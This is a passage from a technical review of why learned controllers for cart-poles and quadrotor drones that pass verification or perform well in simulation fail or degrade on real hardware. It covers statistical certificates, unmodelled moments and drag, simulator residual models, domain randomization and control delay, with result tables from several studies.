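The certificate means that, with 99 percent confidence, the controller breaks a limit or earns less than the minimum reward in at most 1 percent of scenarios. The simplest version of the test needs 459 runs without a failure, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01. Grosu and Smolka's *Monte Carlo Model Checking* calculates the number of runs in the same way, as ln δ / ln(1 − ε), for randomized checks of finite-state systems.

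The stopping rule is stricter in practice. In their paper on SMC-ES, the algorithm the method builds on, Curcio and colleagues write that a policy has to pass "well over 1000 consecutive" random scenarios. Neither paper gives the rule. The later one cites a sequential scheme. *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017) describes an earlier version of that scheme, which estimates a probability to within ±ε. This is harder than showing that the probability lies below ε. After each run, the scheme updates a confidence interval for the probability, calculates how many runs the worst value in that interval would require, and stops once it has done that many.

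If both tolerances are 1 percent and the permitted error is split equally between the interval and the estimate, a policy that never fails would pass after about 1,060 runs, which fits the figure in the SMC-ES paper. A policy that fails about half the time could need up to 26,492 runs.

The additional runs reduce the risk that a bad policy passes by luck, which grows with each verification attempt in the loop. With 459 runs, a policy that fails in slightly more than 1 percent of scenarios has an almost 1 percent chance of passing, so ten attempts could raise the risk to nearly 10 percent. With 1,000 clean runs, the same policy's chance of passing is about 0.004 percent per attempt, so even dozens of attempts add little risk.

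### Results in simulation

Curcio and colleagues compared their controllers with four versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the estimated percentage of scenarios in which each controller broke a safety limit.

| Controller | Cart-pole, original region | Cart-pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
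|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curr-ES-R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with a Lyapunov-based reward | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC correcting the LMI controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

None of the SAC controllers met the 1 percent threshold, even though all four trained with domain randomization. Curcio and colleagues also ran the safety part of the test on 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking and hopping robots, and only 6 passed. The comparison between SAC and the new method is uneven, however, because SAC used much less computation. The new method used up to 1,000 processor cores for 2.5 hours on the cart-pole and 14 hours on the quadrotor (31.5 hours for the robust version), whereas SAC used a single core for about 4 and 10 hours.

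The enlarged regions are 6.14 times the size of the LMI controller's region for the cart-pole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. If these figures are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximize, the average axis grew by about 57 percent in both cases, and the quadrotor's figure is larger because its region has twelve dimensions while the cart-pole's has four.

Because the quadrotor's state has many dimensions, the original region makes up only 0.45 percent of the enlarged one. A controller could therefore fail from every starting state in the original region, the one closest to hover, and still satisfy a 1 percent bound on failures in the enlarged region. Ruling this out requires a separate check of the original region. The table includes one, but it isn't clear that it used the final controller.

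### Successes on hardware

Curcio and colleagues then ran the LMI controller and both neural controllers on a Quanser cart-pole. They started the cart 10, 20 or 28 cm from the target and let it run for 20 seconds, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. Each cell in the table below gives the time until the cart-pole settled and the average position error.

| Start | Fan | LMI | Curr-ES | Curr-ES-R |
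|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | off | 19.1 s, 10 mm | 15.4 s, 8 mm | 1.2 s, 4 mm |
| 20 cm | off | 20.0 s, 23 mm | 14.0 s, 8 mm | 1.4 s, 5 mm |
| 28 cm | off | 19.3 s, 8 mm | 18.8 s, 8 mm | 1.7 s, 3 mm |
| 10 cm | on | 18.4 s, 43 mm | 18.2 s, 28 mm | 1.4 s, 31 mm |
| 20 cm | on | 19.4 s, 45 mm | 19.0 s, 30 mm | 1.7 s, 27 mm |
| 28 cm | on | 2.4 s, 12 mm | 20.0 s, 28 mm | 1.2 s, 3 mm |

All three controllers kept the pole up in every setting. Curr-ES-R was clearly the best and settled in under two seconds each time, even with a fan that its simulator did not include. The simulated results did not predict that Curr-ES would be much slower. It had the same kind of certificate and a slightly higher reward bound in simulation, but it took at least 14 seconds to settle and once needed the whole run.

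The LMI controller's settling times also show how much results can vary between runs. From 28 cm, it settled in 2.4 seconds with the fan on and 19.3 seconds with it off, though the fan is unlikely to have helped.

Before flying the real quadrotor, an ANT-X, the researchers tested the three controllers in the Gazebo robot simulator with a detailed model from the drone's manufacturer. Each controller flew three runs, and all three did about equally well. In the real cage, all three flew a course of waypoints in still air. Curr-ES-R had the smallest tracking error, Curr-ES was faster but less precise, and the LMI controller took longer. With the fan on, both neural controllers still completed the course, even though they set rotor thrusts directly and had no training on the physical drone.

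### Failures, and where they happened

The LMI controller failed on the real quadrotor when the fan was on. Curcio and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between its model and the drone, made worse by the wind. Their explanation is plausible, since both effects belong to the term f′ that the proof leaves out, but they didn't test it by adding wind to the simulator or measuring the mismatch. The failure shows the limits of a proof about a linear model rather than a problem with learning, because the LMI controller isn't a neural network.

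The other failures involve neural controllers from the first stage of training, which had passed verification on the original region before it was enlarged. The cart-pole controller trained without noise did not stabilize the system. The paper doesn't specify where this test was run, but it describes the comparison between early and final controllers as a real-world one, so the test was probably on the physical cart-pole. If so, a learned controller with a valid statistical certificate failed to transfer to hardware. The first-stage quadrotor controllers failed only in Gazebo.

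| Controller | Evidence | Where tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMI, quadrotor | proof for a linear model | hardware, fan off | completed the course slowly |
| LMI, quadrotor | proof for a linear model | hardware, fan on | failed |
| First-stage Curr-ES, cart-pole | statistical | probably hardware | did not stabilize |
| First-stage Curr-ES-R, cart-pole | statistical | probably hardware | completed the task, less steadily than the final version |
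| First-stage Curr-ES, quadrotor | statistical | Gazebo | did not complete the course |
| First-stage Curr-ES-R, quadrotor | statistical | Gazebo | crashed |
| Final Curr-ES and Curr-ES-R, quadrotor | statistical | hardware, fan on and off | completed the course |

The Gazebo failures are still informative because they show that changing the simulator was enough to make the controllers fail. The controllers had passed verification in PyBullet, but the certificate depended on details of PyBullet's model that even another simulator did not share.

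### Does a larger verified region predict success?

Curcio and colleagues conclude from the first-stage results that a larger verified region is "essential" for transfer to hardware without further training. They propose using the region's size as a practical test of whether a controller is ready to deploy. In each pair, the final controller did better than its first-stage version. But there are only four pairs, two of them tested in Gazebo, and the paper doesn't say how many times each controller ran on hardware.

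Besides having a larger region, the final controller in each pair was trained for much longer and on many more of its own failures, and either difference could explain why it does better. The paper doesn't include a controller trained for just as long without enlarging its region, which could separate these effects.

Two of its results also count against the word "essential". Both first-stage cart-pole controllers had a certificate for the original region, but only the one trained with noise completed the task. The LMI controller flew the real quadrotor around the course in still air, even though its certified region was 224 times smaller than the neural controllers' region.

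Two months later, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*. They trained very small networks to control the same two machines at 50 and 100 commands per second. Some networks controlled the machine alone. Others were residual policies, which add a learned correction to the output of a fixed linear controller. They trained both types with noise and applied the same 1 percent thresholds.

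For the quadrotor, the residual policies looked better in simulation. All ten passed verification, compared with seven of the ten stand-alone networks. Cao and colleagues measured region size on a scale from 0 percent (the original region) to 100 percent (the largest that the safety limits allow). At 50 commands per second, the residual policies averaged 94 percent and the stand-alone networks 82 percent. At 100 commands per second, the residual policies averaged 87 percent and the stand-alone networks 86 percent. For each policy type and command rate, they chose the policy with the best combined score for region size and guaranteed reward and flew it on the real drone. The stand-alone networks completed the course, but the residual policies crashed at both command rates.

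Testing in Gazebo would not have prevented this, because the residual policies did better than the stand-alone ones with the manufacturer's model. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that the linear controller inside the residual policy handles differences between the model and the real drone badly. They may be right, but an LMI controller of the same general kind had flown the same type of drone on its own in the August study. The learned correction may therefore have contributed to the crashes, for instance by relying on the linear controller to behave as it does in simulation. Flying the same drone with the linear controller alone, and then with the correction added, would help to show whether it did.

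The cart-pole results are more mixed. Starting 28 cm from the target, the stand-alone networks stabilized the real machine at both 50 and 100 commands per second. The residual policies oscillated slightly at the lower rate and continuously at the higher one, although their verified regions were on average about as large as those of the stand-alone networks. Six policies trained with SAC had also passed verification, but only on the original region. All three that the researchers ran on the real cart-pole oscillated or became unstable. Region size would have predicted the problems with the SAC policies, but not those with the residual policies.

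Cao and colleagues took eleven policies that had passed the 1 percent safety test and ran them on the two machines. Four worked well, five oscillated or were unstable, and two crashed. Because the team chose difficult tests and ran only one policy of each type, these numbers don't give a general failure rate. But they suggest that neither a certificate nor the size of the region it covers is a sufficient test for deployment. The two studies also don't show how much verification helps, because neither ran an unverified neural controller on hardware for comparison.

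In the August paper, Curcio and colleagues discuss only two limitations, the resources needed for training and the choice of step size for enlarging the region. They leave "tighter links between statistical verification and real-world guarantees" to future work. Writing after the crashes, Cao and colleagues state directly that the guarantees depend on how faithful the simulator is, and that they may not hold on the physical machine if there is a built-in bias, such as a poorly matched linear controller. They plan to use data from real machines to improve the simulator.

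## Quadrotors pushed off course by forces and moments missing from the model

When their linear controller failed in the wind, Curcio and colleagues suspected a mismatch between the model and the drone but didn't measure it. A group at Delft University of Technology measured such a mismatch on the Parrot Bebop, a small consumer quadrotor. The group's neural controller flew cleanly in simulation but dived and overshot its targets on the real drone. Before the real flights, the group had validated the controller only in simulation, as had the other quadrotor teams discussed below.

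### A drone that dived towards its target

In *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control*, Ferede, de Croon and colleagues (2023) wanted the Bebop to fly from hover at one point to hover at another using as little energy as possible. Their network issued rotor-level commands.

An optimization program computed 100,000 energy-optimal trajectories in the plant model from random starting states. Each trajectory pairs its states with the best rotor speeds for them. The network, with three hidden layers of 120 units, learned to reproduce those rotor speeds from 90,000 of the trajectories. On the other 10,000, its typical error was about 1.7 percent of the command range.

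The drone had to visit the corners of a 3 by 4 m rectangle, with a new target every 4 seconds. In ten simulated laps, the paths nearly overlapped and the drone reached each corner without overshooting. The researchers then flew ten laps in a netted hall where a motion-capture system tracked the drone. The real paths were more spread out and bulged to one side. On the 4 m forward leg, the drone lost too much height, which made it speed up and overshoot the next corner. It didn't crash, so the failure affected performance but not safety.

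### Measuring the missing moment

A quadrotor steers by tilting, and it tilts by running some rotors faster than others. The turning effect of a force is called a moment. The model gives the moments for roll (M_x), pitch (M_y) and yaw (M_z) as

M_x = k_p (ω₁² − ω₂² − ω₃² + ω₄²) + k_pv v_y
M_y = k_q (ω₁² + ω₂² − ω₃² − ω₄²) + k_qv v_x
M_z = k_r1 (−ω₁ + ω₂ − ω₃ + ω₄) + k_r2 (−ω₁′ + ω₂′ − ω₃′ + ω₄′) − k_rr r

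where ω₁ to ω₄ are the rotor speeds, v_x and v_y are the drone's forward and sideways speeds, r is its yaw rate, and each k is a constant fitted to recorded flights. In the pitch equation, rotors 1 and 2 are at the front. If they spin faster than the rear pair, the nose rises. The last term adds a moment proportional to forward speed, a simple allowance for the air flowing past the drone.

To check these equations, Ferede and colleagues worked out the real moments from the gyroscope, which measures the rotation rates Ω. With I for the drone's moments of inertia, the laws of motion give

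M_measured = I Ω′ + Ω × IΩ

They then put the rotor speeds recorded on the same flight into the model and compared the results. For pitch, the two curves differed by an amount that changed slowly and was mostly negative. Something missing from the equations was pushing the nose down, which would explain the dive.

The researchers later prepared a network for leftover pitching moments of up to 0.04 N m, about a fifth of the largest pitching moment the rotors could produce within the speed limits of this test. If unopposed, a moment that large would tip a level Bebop by about 9 degrees in a tenth of a second.

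The network did respond to the tilt that the extra moment caused. But it had learned the best rotor speeds for a drone with no extra moment, and it had no memory with which to detect one. A steady moment therefore left a steady error, much as a constant disturbance shifts the resting point of a simple linear controller. An inner controller would have hidden much of the problem, because it compares the measured rotation with the commanded one and keeps adjusting the motors, whatever the cause of the difference.

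### Feeding the leftover moment to the network

Ferede and colleagues added a constant external moment to the model rather than look for a better formula for the pitching moment. They computed another 100,000 optimal trajectories, drawing a different value of the external moment for each. The new network has three extra inputs, one for each component of this moment. In flight, the drone's computer subtracts the modelled moment from the measured one many times a second and passes the difference to the network, which adjusts the rotor speeds.

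The estimate lags slightly because the computer must first smooth the noisy gyroscope signal. The network also treats the leftover moment as constant. The delay and this assumption limit the method to errors that change slowly, as the pitching error did.

On the same rectangle, the paths no longer bulged to one side, the drone overshot much less on the forward leg, and it used less energy. But the real drone still took longer and used more energy than the simulated one, and it still overshot somewhat at the second corner. Ferede and colleagues attribute these remaining differences to other unmodelled effects, which they did not identify.

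Together, the measurements and the successful repair are good evidence that missing moments caused much of the failure. The researchers didn't add the measured moment to the simulator to check whether the simulated drone would also dive, and they didn't establish what caused the moment. They call it aerodynamic, but the Bebop's unusually flexible frame also makes the drone hard to model.

The repair also handled a moment from a different source. The researchers hung a weight on the left side of the drone, which produced a rolling moment of 0.06 N m. Flown by an adaptive network trained to pass through the corners without stopping, the drone completed four laps, though more slowly than without the weight. A conventional controller following a precomputed path also flew with the weight, but it crashed when the researchers raised its speed setting, and one rotor had reached its limit by then.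 Without the weight, this controller could fly faster than the network.

### Faster in simulation, level in the air

Racing leaves less room to correct errors of this kind because at least one rotor is always at its limit in the fastest possible flight. In *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023) trained networks for the same drone on goals ranging from least energy to least time. Average command errors of 3 to 8 percent were enough to make the networks trained almost purely for speed hard to keep stable, even in a simulator with the same equations as the training data and no disturbances.

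Later that year, Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, raced two learned controllers against each other on a Bebop. The course had four gates, each 1 m wide, around a 3 by 4 m rectangle. One network gave rotor-level commands, and the other gave thrust-and-rate commands.

The simulator for the rotor-level network used two small neural networks, fitted to flight data, to correct its thrust and moments. In flight, the rotor-level network also received live estimates of the remaining errors in both. The simulator for the other control network was much simpler, with basic drag and an inner controller that followed each command with a lag of 0.03 seconds.

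Each network flew six laps in simulation and then made five real flights of six laps each. The real times below are averages over the five flights.

| | Lap 1, simulated | Lap 1, real | Laps 2–6, simulated | Laps 2–6, real | Total, simulated | Total, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor-level commands | 2.97 s | 3.22 s | 12.78 s | 14.12 s | 15.75 s | 17.35 s |
| Thrust-and-rate commands | 3.20 s | 3.28 s | 13.94 s | 14.12 s | 17.14 s | 17.40 s |

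In simulation, the rotor-level network was 1.39 seconds faster. On the real drone, its average lead was 0.05 seconds, well within the variation from flight to flight. The 0.17-second lead reported in the abstract compares only the fastest flight of each network. All five of the rotor-level network's first laps on the real drone were faster than any of the other network's, by 0.06 seconds on average, but after that the two were level.

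Ferede and colleagues suggest that the motors explain part of the loss. The simulator assumed that each rotor approaches its commanded speed u according to

ω′ = (u − ω) / τ

where τ is a time constant. The rotor covers 63 percent of the remaining difference in τ seconds. In the fastest real flight, the rotor speeds departed visibly from this curve.

Small errors in τ noticeably change the predicted rotor speed. If a rotor turning at 5,000 rpm receives a command for 10,000, after 0.03 seconds it will have reached about 7,000 rpm if τ is 0.06 seconds, but about 8,200 if τ is 0.03. The Delft group published both values for the Bebop in 2023, 0.06 in the first study and 0.03 in the study by Origer and colleagues.

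The moment estimate that worked well in the first study couldn't correct this error, because it compares the measured moment with the one the model predicts from the measured rotor speeds. If a rotor reaches its speed late, both moments are late together and the difference between them stays near zero.

The inner controller's real response also differed from the lag assumed in the model, but the controller kept correcting the motors in flight, and its commands were less extreme. Ferede and colleagues had limited the thrust and rotation rates it could receive, based on the fastest stable flight they could achieve on the real drone. These limits excluded commands that the drone couldn't follow, whereas the rotor-level network could use the full range of rotor speeds in the simulator. This probably accounts for some of the difference between the two gaps (1.60 seconds against 0.26), and it means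 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of command level.

The motor explanation remains a proposed cause because nobody put the measured motor response into the simulator to see whether the lap times rose to match.

### A real quadrotor that was steadier than its simulation

Leaving a force out of the model can also make a controller perform worse in simulation than on hardware. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues trained a network at ETH Zurich in a deliberately crude simulator that treated the drone as a rigid body with four thrusts and no air drag. The network set the rotor thrusts with some help from a conventional controller too weak to stabilize the drone alone.

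In 100 simulated runs from random positions, orientations and speeds, the quadrotor hit the ground 4 times. The researchers then threw a real quadrotor into the air almost upside down at around 5 m/s and switched on the controller as it began to fall. The quadrotor flipped over and steadied itself. When they simulated the throws from the recorded launch states, the real quadrotor was more stable than the simulated one.

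Hwangbo and colleagues credit air drag and gyroscopic effects, both missing from the simulator. They didn't test this, but the part about drag makes sense, because drag always opposes motion through the air and so takes energy out of a tumbling drone. Its size is not negligible either. The drag that the Delft group measured on the Bebop would slow a drone flying at 5 m/s by about 1.7 m/s every second, a sixth of the acceleration due to gravity. (The Bebop is a different aircraft, so this is only a rough guide.)

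But when the same drone followed waypoints around a 1 m square, its tracking error was higher than with conventional controllers, which the researchers attribute to training without disturbances. They also list effects their simulator got wrong, including the changed airflow near the floor, shifts in weight when they swapped batteries, and rotors that sped up faster than they slowed down. The Delft motor equation has a single time constant, so it couldn't represent that last effect.

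Whether a missing force does harm therefore depends on its direction and the task. Drag helps a drone recover from a throw but slows it in a race. The Bebop's extra moment pushed the nose the same way on most of the forward leg, so its effects built up.

### How Swift corrected its simulator with flight data

The Delft repair estimates model errors during flight, whereas a group at the University of Zurich recorded them beforehand and added them to the simulator. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's racing drone, Swift, which won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its network gives thrust-and-rate commands.

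Swift's simulator already calculated drag and aerodynamic moments from formulas with linear and squared speed terms. The researchers fitted the constants to flights on the race track. They trained a first policy in this simulator and flew it on the real track, with motion capture supplying its position. Three such runs gave about 50 seconds of data, which they used to build two models of the remaining errors, called residual models.

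The first model covers the drone's motion. For a given state and thrust command, it finds the five most similar samples among 800 to 1,000 recorded ones and uses them to predict how far the real acceleration will differ from the simulated one. The second model covers perception. At high speed the camera image blurs, and the drone's estimate of its own position drifts. This drift varies from run to run, so the researchers used Gaussian processes, which produce many different error histories that are all plausible given the data.

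They added both models to the simulator and continued training there for a fifth of the original number of steps. Repeating the whole cycle with new flights brought almost no further improvement.

To show that the corrections mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's policy in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealised simulator, one trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path. All three alternatives completed the track under ideal conditions. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic perception errors, none of them finished a lap, while Swift's policy always did. The researchers acknowledge that Swift had an advantage because only its policy had learned from real flight data. When they gave the alternatives the same perception data, all three got further, but none finished reliably.

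Swift's corrections apply to one drone on one track, as Kaufmann and colleagues say. The lookup table is no use in states the drone never visited during those 50 seconds. If someone hung a weight on one side of the drone, Swift's inner controller might compensate, but the residual model would be wrong. The Delft method can respond to a new turning moment within a fraction of a second, but it can't anticipate an error that recurs at the same corner on every lap.

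### Delft's racing controllers in 2025 and 2026

The Delft group kept rotor-level commands and came to rely more on domain randomization. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (April 2025), Ferede, Blaha and colleagues trained networks for two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers, on a figure-of-eight course with seven gates. They varied every model parameter by up to 10, 20 or 30 percent, or not at all. They also trained a general network on ranges wide enough to include both drones. Each network flew three 12-second flights per drone, and the researchers simulated every flight from the same starting state. The table gives the number of gates passed.

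| Randomization | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| General network | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

The networks trained without randomization performed best in simulation but failed on both drones. Randomization of 10 percent was enough to get the drones around the course. More randomization made the simulated flights slower and brought the real results closer to the simulated ones, but every network still passed fewer gates in real flight than in simulation.

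In a separate simulated test of 1,000 runs each, the 3-inch networks with 20 and 30 percent randomization never crashed. That is more than twice the 459 crash-free runs needed for a simple certificate that the crash rate is below 1 percent, though Ferede and colleagues don't claim one. Such a certificate would not have covered the loss of speed. They don't identify what caused that loss, but their model left out gyroscopic effects and the part of drag that grows with the square of speed, either of which could have contributed.

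Later Delft simulators include both. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions there. It reached 28 m/s (about 100 km/h), and at such speeds the older equations no longer fitted the flight data. The group added a drag term that grows with the square of speed and made thrust depend on how the air meets the propellers. They also added gyroscopic terms, because the drone carries its battery at the front and its computer at the rear, so rotation about one axis affects rotation about the others. To measure this effect, they took off the propellers, threw the drone spinning into the air and recorded its rotation as it fell.

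On the fastest lap, the measured forces, moments and rotor speeds still differed substantially from the improved model's basic values, at times by more than 30 percent. The network, which had trained with most parameters varying by 45 or 50 percent, finished the lap. Lap times in simulation, averaged over 100 runs with parameters varied by 30 percent, were close to the real ones. The difference was clearly smaller than the 10 percent gap of 2023, partly because the real drone was compared with a range of simulated ones.

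Bahnam and colleagues explain that crash rates were harder to predict because the simulator doesn't accurately reproduce errors in the camera-based position estimate. The controller that won the time trial crashed in two of its seven flights. Both times, hard manoeuvres and vibration had pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the false readings made the drone's position estimate wrong.

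*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), also from Delft, replaced the separate position estimate with a single learned system that turns outlines of the gates into motor commands. During training, the team pushed the simulated drone with random accelerations of up to 3 m/s² along each axis, about a third of gravity, rather than trying to model every missing force. They also added random moments and errors in the motor commands. The real drone then completed 75 laps on three small tracks without a crash, excluding one flight that the team aborted because the software failed to register a gate.

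For a larger and faster track, Verraest and colleagues also varied the top rotor speed at random during training to make up for "imperfect actuator response modeling". Motor response was still a known weakness two years after the Bebop races. Five of the six flights on this track succeeded, and the drone that crashed had its camera mounted at an angle outside the training range. The simulator also omits the contact forces at take-off, so the researchers set up the training so that the drone would climb before accelerating forward. Although the system learns to estimate many of the drone's parameters in flight, it couldn't estimate drag even in simulation.

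To prevent the accelerometer crashes, the competition team did the opposite of what it had done with the Bebop, where sensor measurements corrected the model. When the racing drone's measured acceleration differs too much from the modelled one, the computer discards the measurement and uses the model. Two of four flights crashed before this change and none of three after it. That is too few flights to prove much, but when the researchers replayed the data from the crashes, the corrected estimate showed the drone heading for the gate it hit. The change makes the position estimate depend on the model during the most violent manoeuvres, so an error in the modelled thrust or drag can now give the controller a wrong position.

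## Quadrotor controllers defeated by delay

A simulator can model every force and moment correctly and still get the timing wrong. A simple one applies each command the instant the network computes it. On a real quadrotor, the measurement has to reach the computer, the network has to run, and the command may have to cross a radio link before the motors can respond. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) tested how well learned controllers tolerate this delay. Tolerance depended heavily on how directly the network commanded the rotors. The team validated the controllers in simulation before flight.

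### Three levels of command

Researchers from the Zurich group that later built Swift trained three kinds of policy. The first outputs a desired velocity and yaw rate, and a full conventional control system works out how to tilt the drone and drive its motors. The second sends thrust-and-rate commands to an inner controller. The third sets the thrust of each rotor directly, and the rotor holds that thrust until the next command arrives.

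Everything else was the same for each policy, including the network architecture, the inputs and the rate of 50 commands per second. The inputs covered the drone's last ten states and the next ten points of the path it had to follow. The training simulator included motor lag and a simple drag term, but no delay.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained ten policies of each kind and tested them on eight trajectories. The easiest was a hover, and the hardest was a racing trajectory that reached 14.2 m/s and required thrust of 3.4 times the drone's weight.

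### Equal in one simulator, far apart in another

The first test used a simulator identical to the one used in training. The second used a simulator with a much more accurate model of the airflow past the propellers, fitted to real flight data, which made it too slow for training. It also delayed every command by 20 ms to imitate a wireless link. The table gives the average distance from the intended path, in centimetres, for six of the eight trajectories.

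| Trajectory (top speed) | Velocity, perfect model | Thrust-and-rate, perfect model | Rotor-level, perfect model | Velocity, better simulator | Thrust-and-rate, better simulator | Rotor-level, better simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 7.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 11.3 |
| Random C (8.9 m/s) | 85.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 78.9 | 2.6 | 17.6 |
| Race A (10.5 m/s) | 121.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 144.0 | 5.6 | crash |
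| Race B (12.0 m/s) | 170.2 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 171.4 | 10.0 | crash |
| Split-S (12.4 m/s) | 92.1 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 83.8 | 6.9 | crash |
| Race C (14.2 m/s) | 197.9 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 176.7 | 14.9 | crash |

With a perfect model, policies using rotor-level commands and those using thrust-and-rate commands performed about equally well, though the rotor-level policies were slightly better on the hardest trajectory. In the better simulator, the rotor-level policies crashed on all four racing-type trajectories, while the thrust-and-rate policies lost only a few centimetres of accuracy. The change of simulator hardly affected the velocity policies, but they were already up to 2 m off course. A velocity command doesn't account for how quickly a drone can tilt and accelerate, so these policies can't use the drone's full agility.

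"Crash" in this table means that at least one of the ten policies crashed, so the table doesn't give crash rates. The problem isn't specific to learned controllers. A conventional controller that set the rotor thrusts directly also crashed on Race B and Race C, whereas one that gave thrust-and-rate commands completed everything.

The second test changed the delay, the aerodynamics and the training method at once. Its policies were trained with domain randomization, which made the rotor-level policies learn more slowly and perform substantially worse by the end of training. To isolate the effect of delay, Kaufmann and colleagues also varied it separately on three trajectories. The rotor-level policies were again the most sensitive. With a delay of 60 ms, the thrust-and-rate policies could hover without a noticeable loss of accuracy but crashed on the racing trajectory.

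### What 60 milliseconds does to a fast loop

A drone flying at 14 m/s travels 84 cm in 60 ms. A controller designed to account for the delay can compensate for much of this, because the drone's path over such a short time is fairly predictable. Rotation leaves less room for error, because on Race C the drone turns at up to 11.6 radians per second, or 40 degrees in 60 ms. By the time a command takes effect, the thrust may point in a very different direction from the one the command was computed for.

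Delay can also make a loop unstable when the drone is barely moving. Suppose the drone has an unwanted rotation rate r, and the controller brakes it in proportion to the latest measurement, which is τ seconds old:

r′(t) = −k r(t − τ)

The gain k sets how hard the controller brakes. With no delay and k = 30 per second, 5 percent of the unwanted rotation remains after a tenth of a second. With a delay, the controller keeps braking after the rotation has stopped, so the drone starts turning the other way.

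The borderline case is an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks, r = sin(ωt). Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt), and the braking term is −k sin(ωt − ωτ). If ωτ = π/2, the braking term becomes k cos(ωt), so the two sides match when ω = k. The loop is therefore stable only if

kτ < π/2

With a 20 ms delay, k can be as high as 79 per second. With a 60 ms delay, the limit is 26, so the controller with k = 30 makes the wobble grow. These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't come from the benchmark. A real drone's limit is lower, because the motors take time to change speed and the drone holds each command for 20 ms.

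A rotor-level policy has to do this braking itself, across the delayed link. With thrust-and-rate commands, the inner controller does it on board, using gyroscope readings that never cross the radio link. The network still works with old measurements, but it only has to set how fast the drone should turn to reach the right tilt. A gain of perhaps 8 per second is enough for that slower loop, and at that gain a 60 ms delay is well within the limit.

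A rotor-level network could in principle learn to compensate for delay. Its ten past states cover about 0.2 seconds, which should be enough to estimate where the drone is now. But these networks trained without any delay, and the domain randomization, which varied mass, inertia, gravity and drag, didn't prepare them for late commands.

### The real flights

The physical system had a delay of 60 ms, three times the value in the better simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues decided they couldn't deploy the rotor-level policies and flew five policies of each of the other two kinds, plus the conventional thrust-and-rate controller. The errors are again in centimetres, and dashes mark trajectories missing from the published simulator results.

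| Trajectory | Thrust-and-rate, better simulator | Thrust-and-rate, real | Conventional, better simulator | Conventional, real | Velocity, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Random A | 1.2 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 60.0 |
| Random B | 2.2 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 87.0 |
| Random C | 2.6 | 47.8 | 2.6 | 14.0 | 134.8 |
| Circle | – | 31.8 | – | 25.0 | 170.7 |
| Figure of eight | – | 26.8 | – | 16.0 | 189.5 |
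| Racing track | – | 53.0 | – | 20.0 | 200.8 |

The thrust-and-rate policies flew at more than 45 km/h (12.5 m/s), about three times as fast as earlier learned controllers, but their error on Random C was 18 times as large as in the better simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues mainly blame changing battery voltage, an inaccurate conversion from thrust to motor commands, and uneven weight distribution. They didn't test these causes separately, and the extra 40 ms of delay could also have contributed.

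Controllers above an inner controller can also differ in robustness. On Random C, the conventional controller had the same error as the learned policies in simulation, but less than a third of their error on the real drone.

### A crash that happened only in simulation

The rotor-level policies in this benchmark never flew on hardware, so the case against flying them rests on simulation, and the simulator's results with delay did not always match real flight. In simulation, the thrust-and-rate policies crashed on a racing trajectory at 60 ms of delay, yet the same kind of policy completed a real racing track with that delay. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The real track may have been easier, or the simulation may have been too pessimistic, in which case the rotor-level policies might also have done better than expected in slow flight. Still, not flying them was sensible, because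 their hovering error had already grown from 1 cm to 11 cm in the better simulator at a third of the real delay.

In the benchmark, changing simulators exposed a weakness before it damaged any hardware, as it did for the quadrotor controllers that passed statistical verification in PyBullet and then failed in Gazebo. But the benchmark's second simulator included a delay only because the researchers knew about wireless latency. If they had improved only the aerodynamics, the rotor-level policies might have looked safer than they were.

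### Training with the delay included

Once engineers know about a delay, they can include it in training. *FlightBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps two navigation policies trained by reinforcement learning. One policy had full information about the obstacles, while the other relied on a camera. The team trained one version of each policy with random delays of 25 to 50 ms and another with none, then flew each version ten times through a difficult course in a simulator where messages between programs took about 45 ms.

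| Policy | Successful runs, trained with delay | Successful runs, trained without delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full obstacle information | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Camera | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

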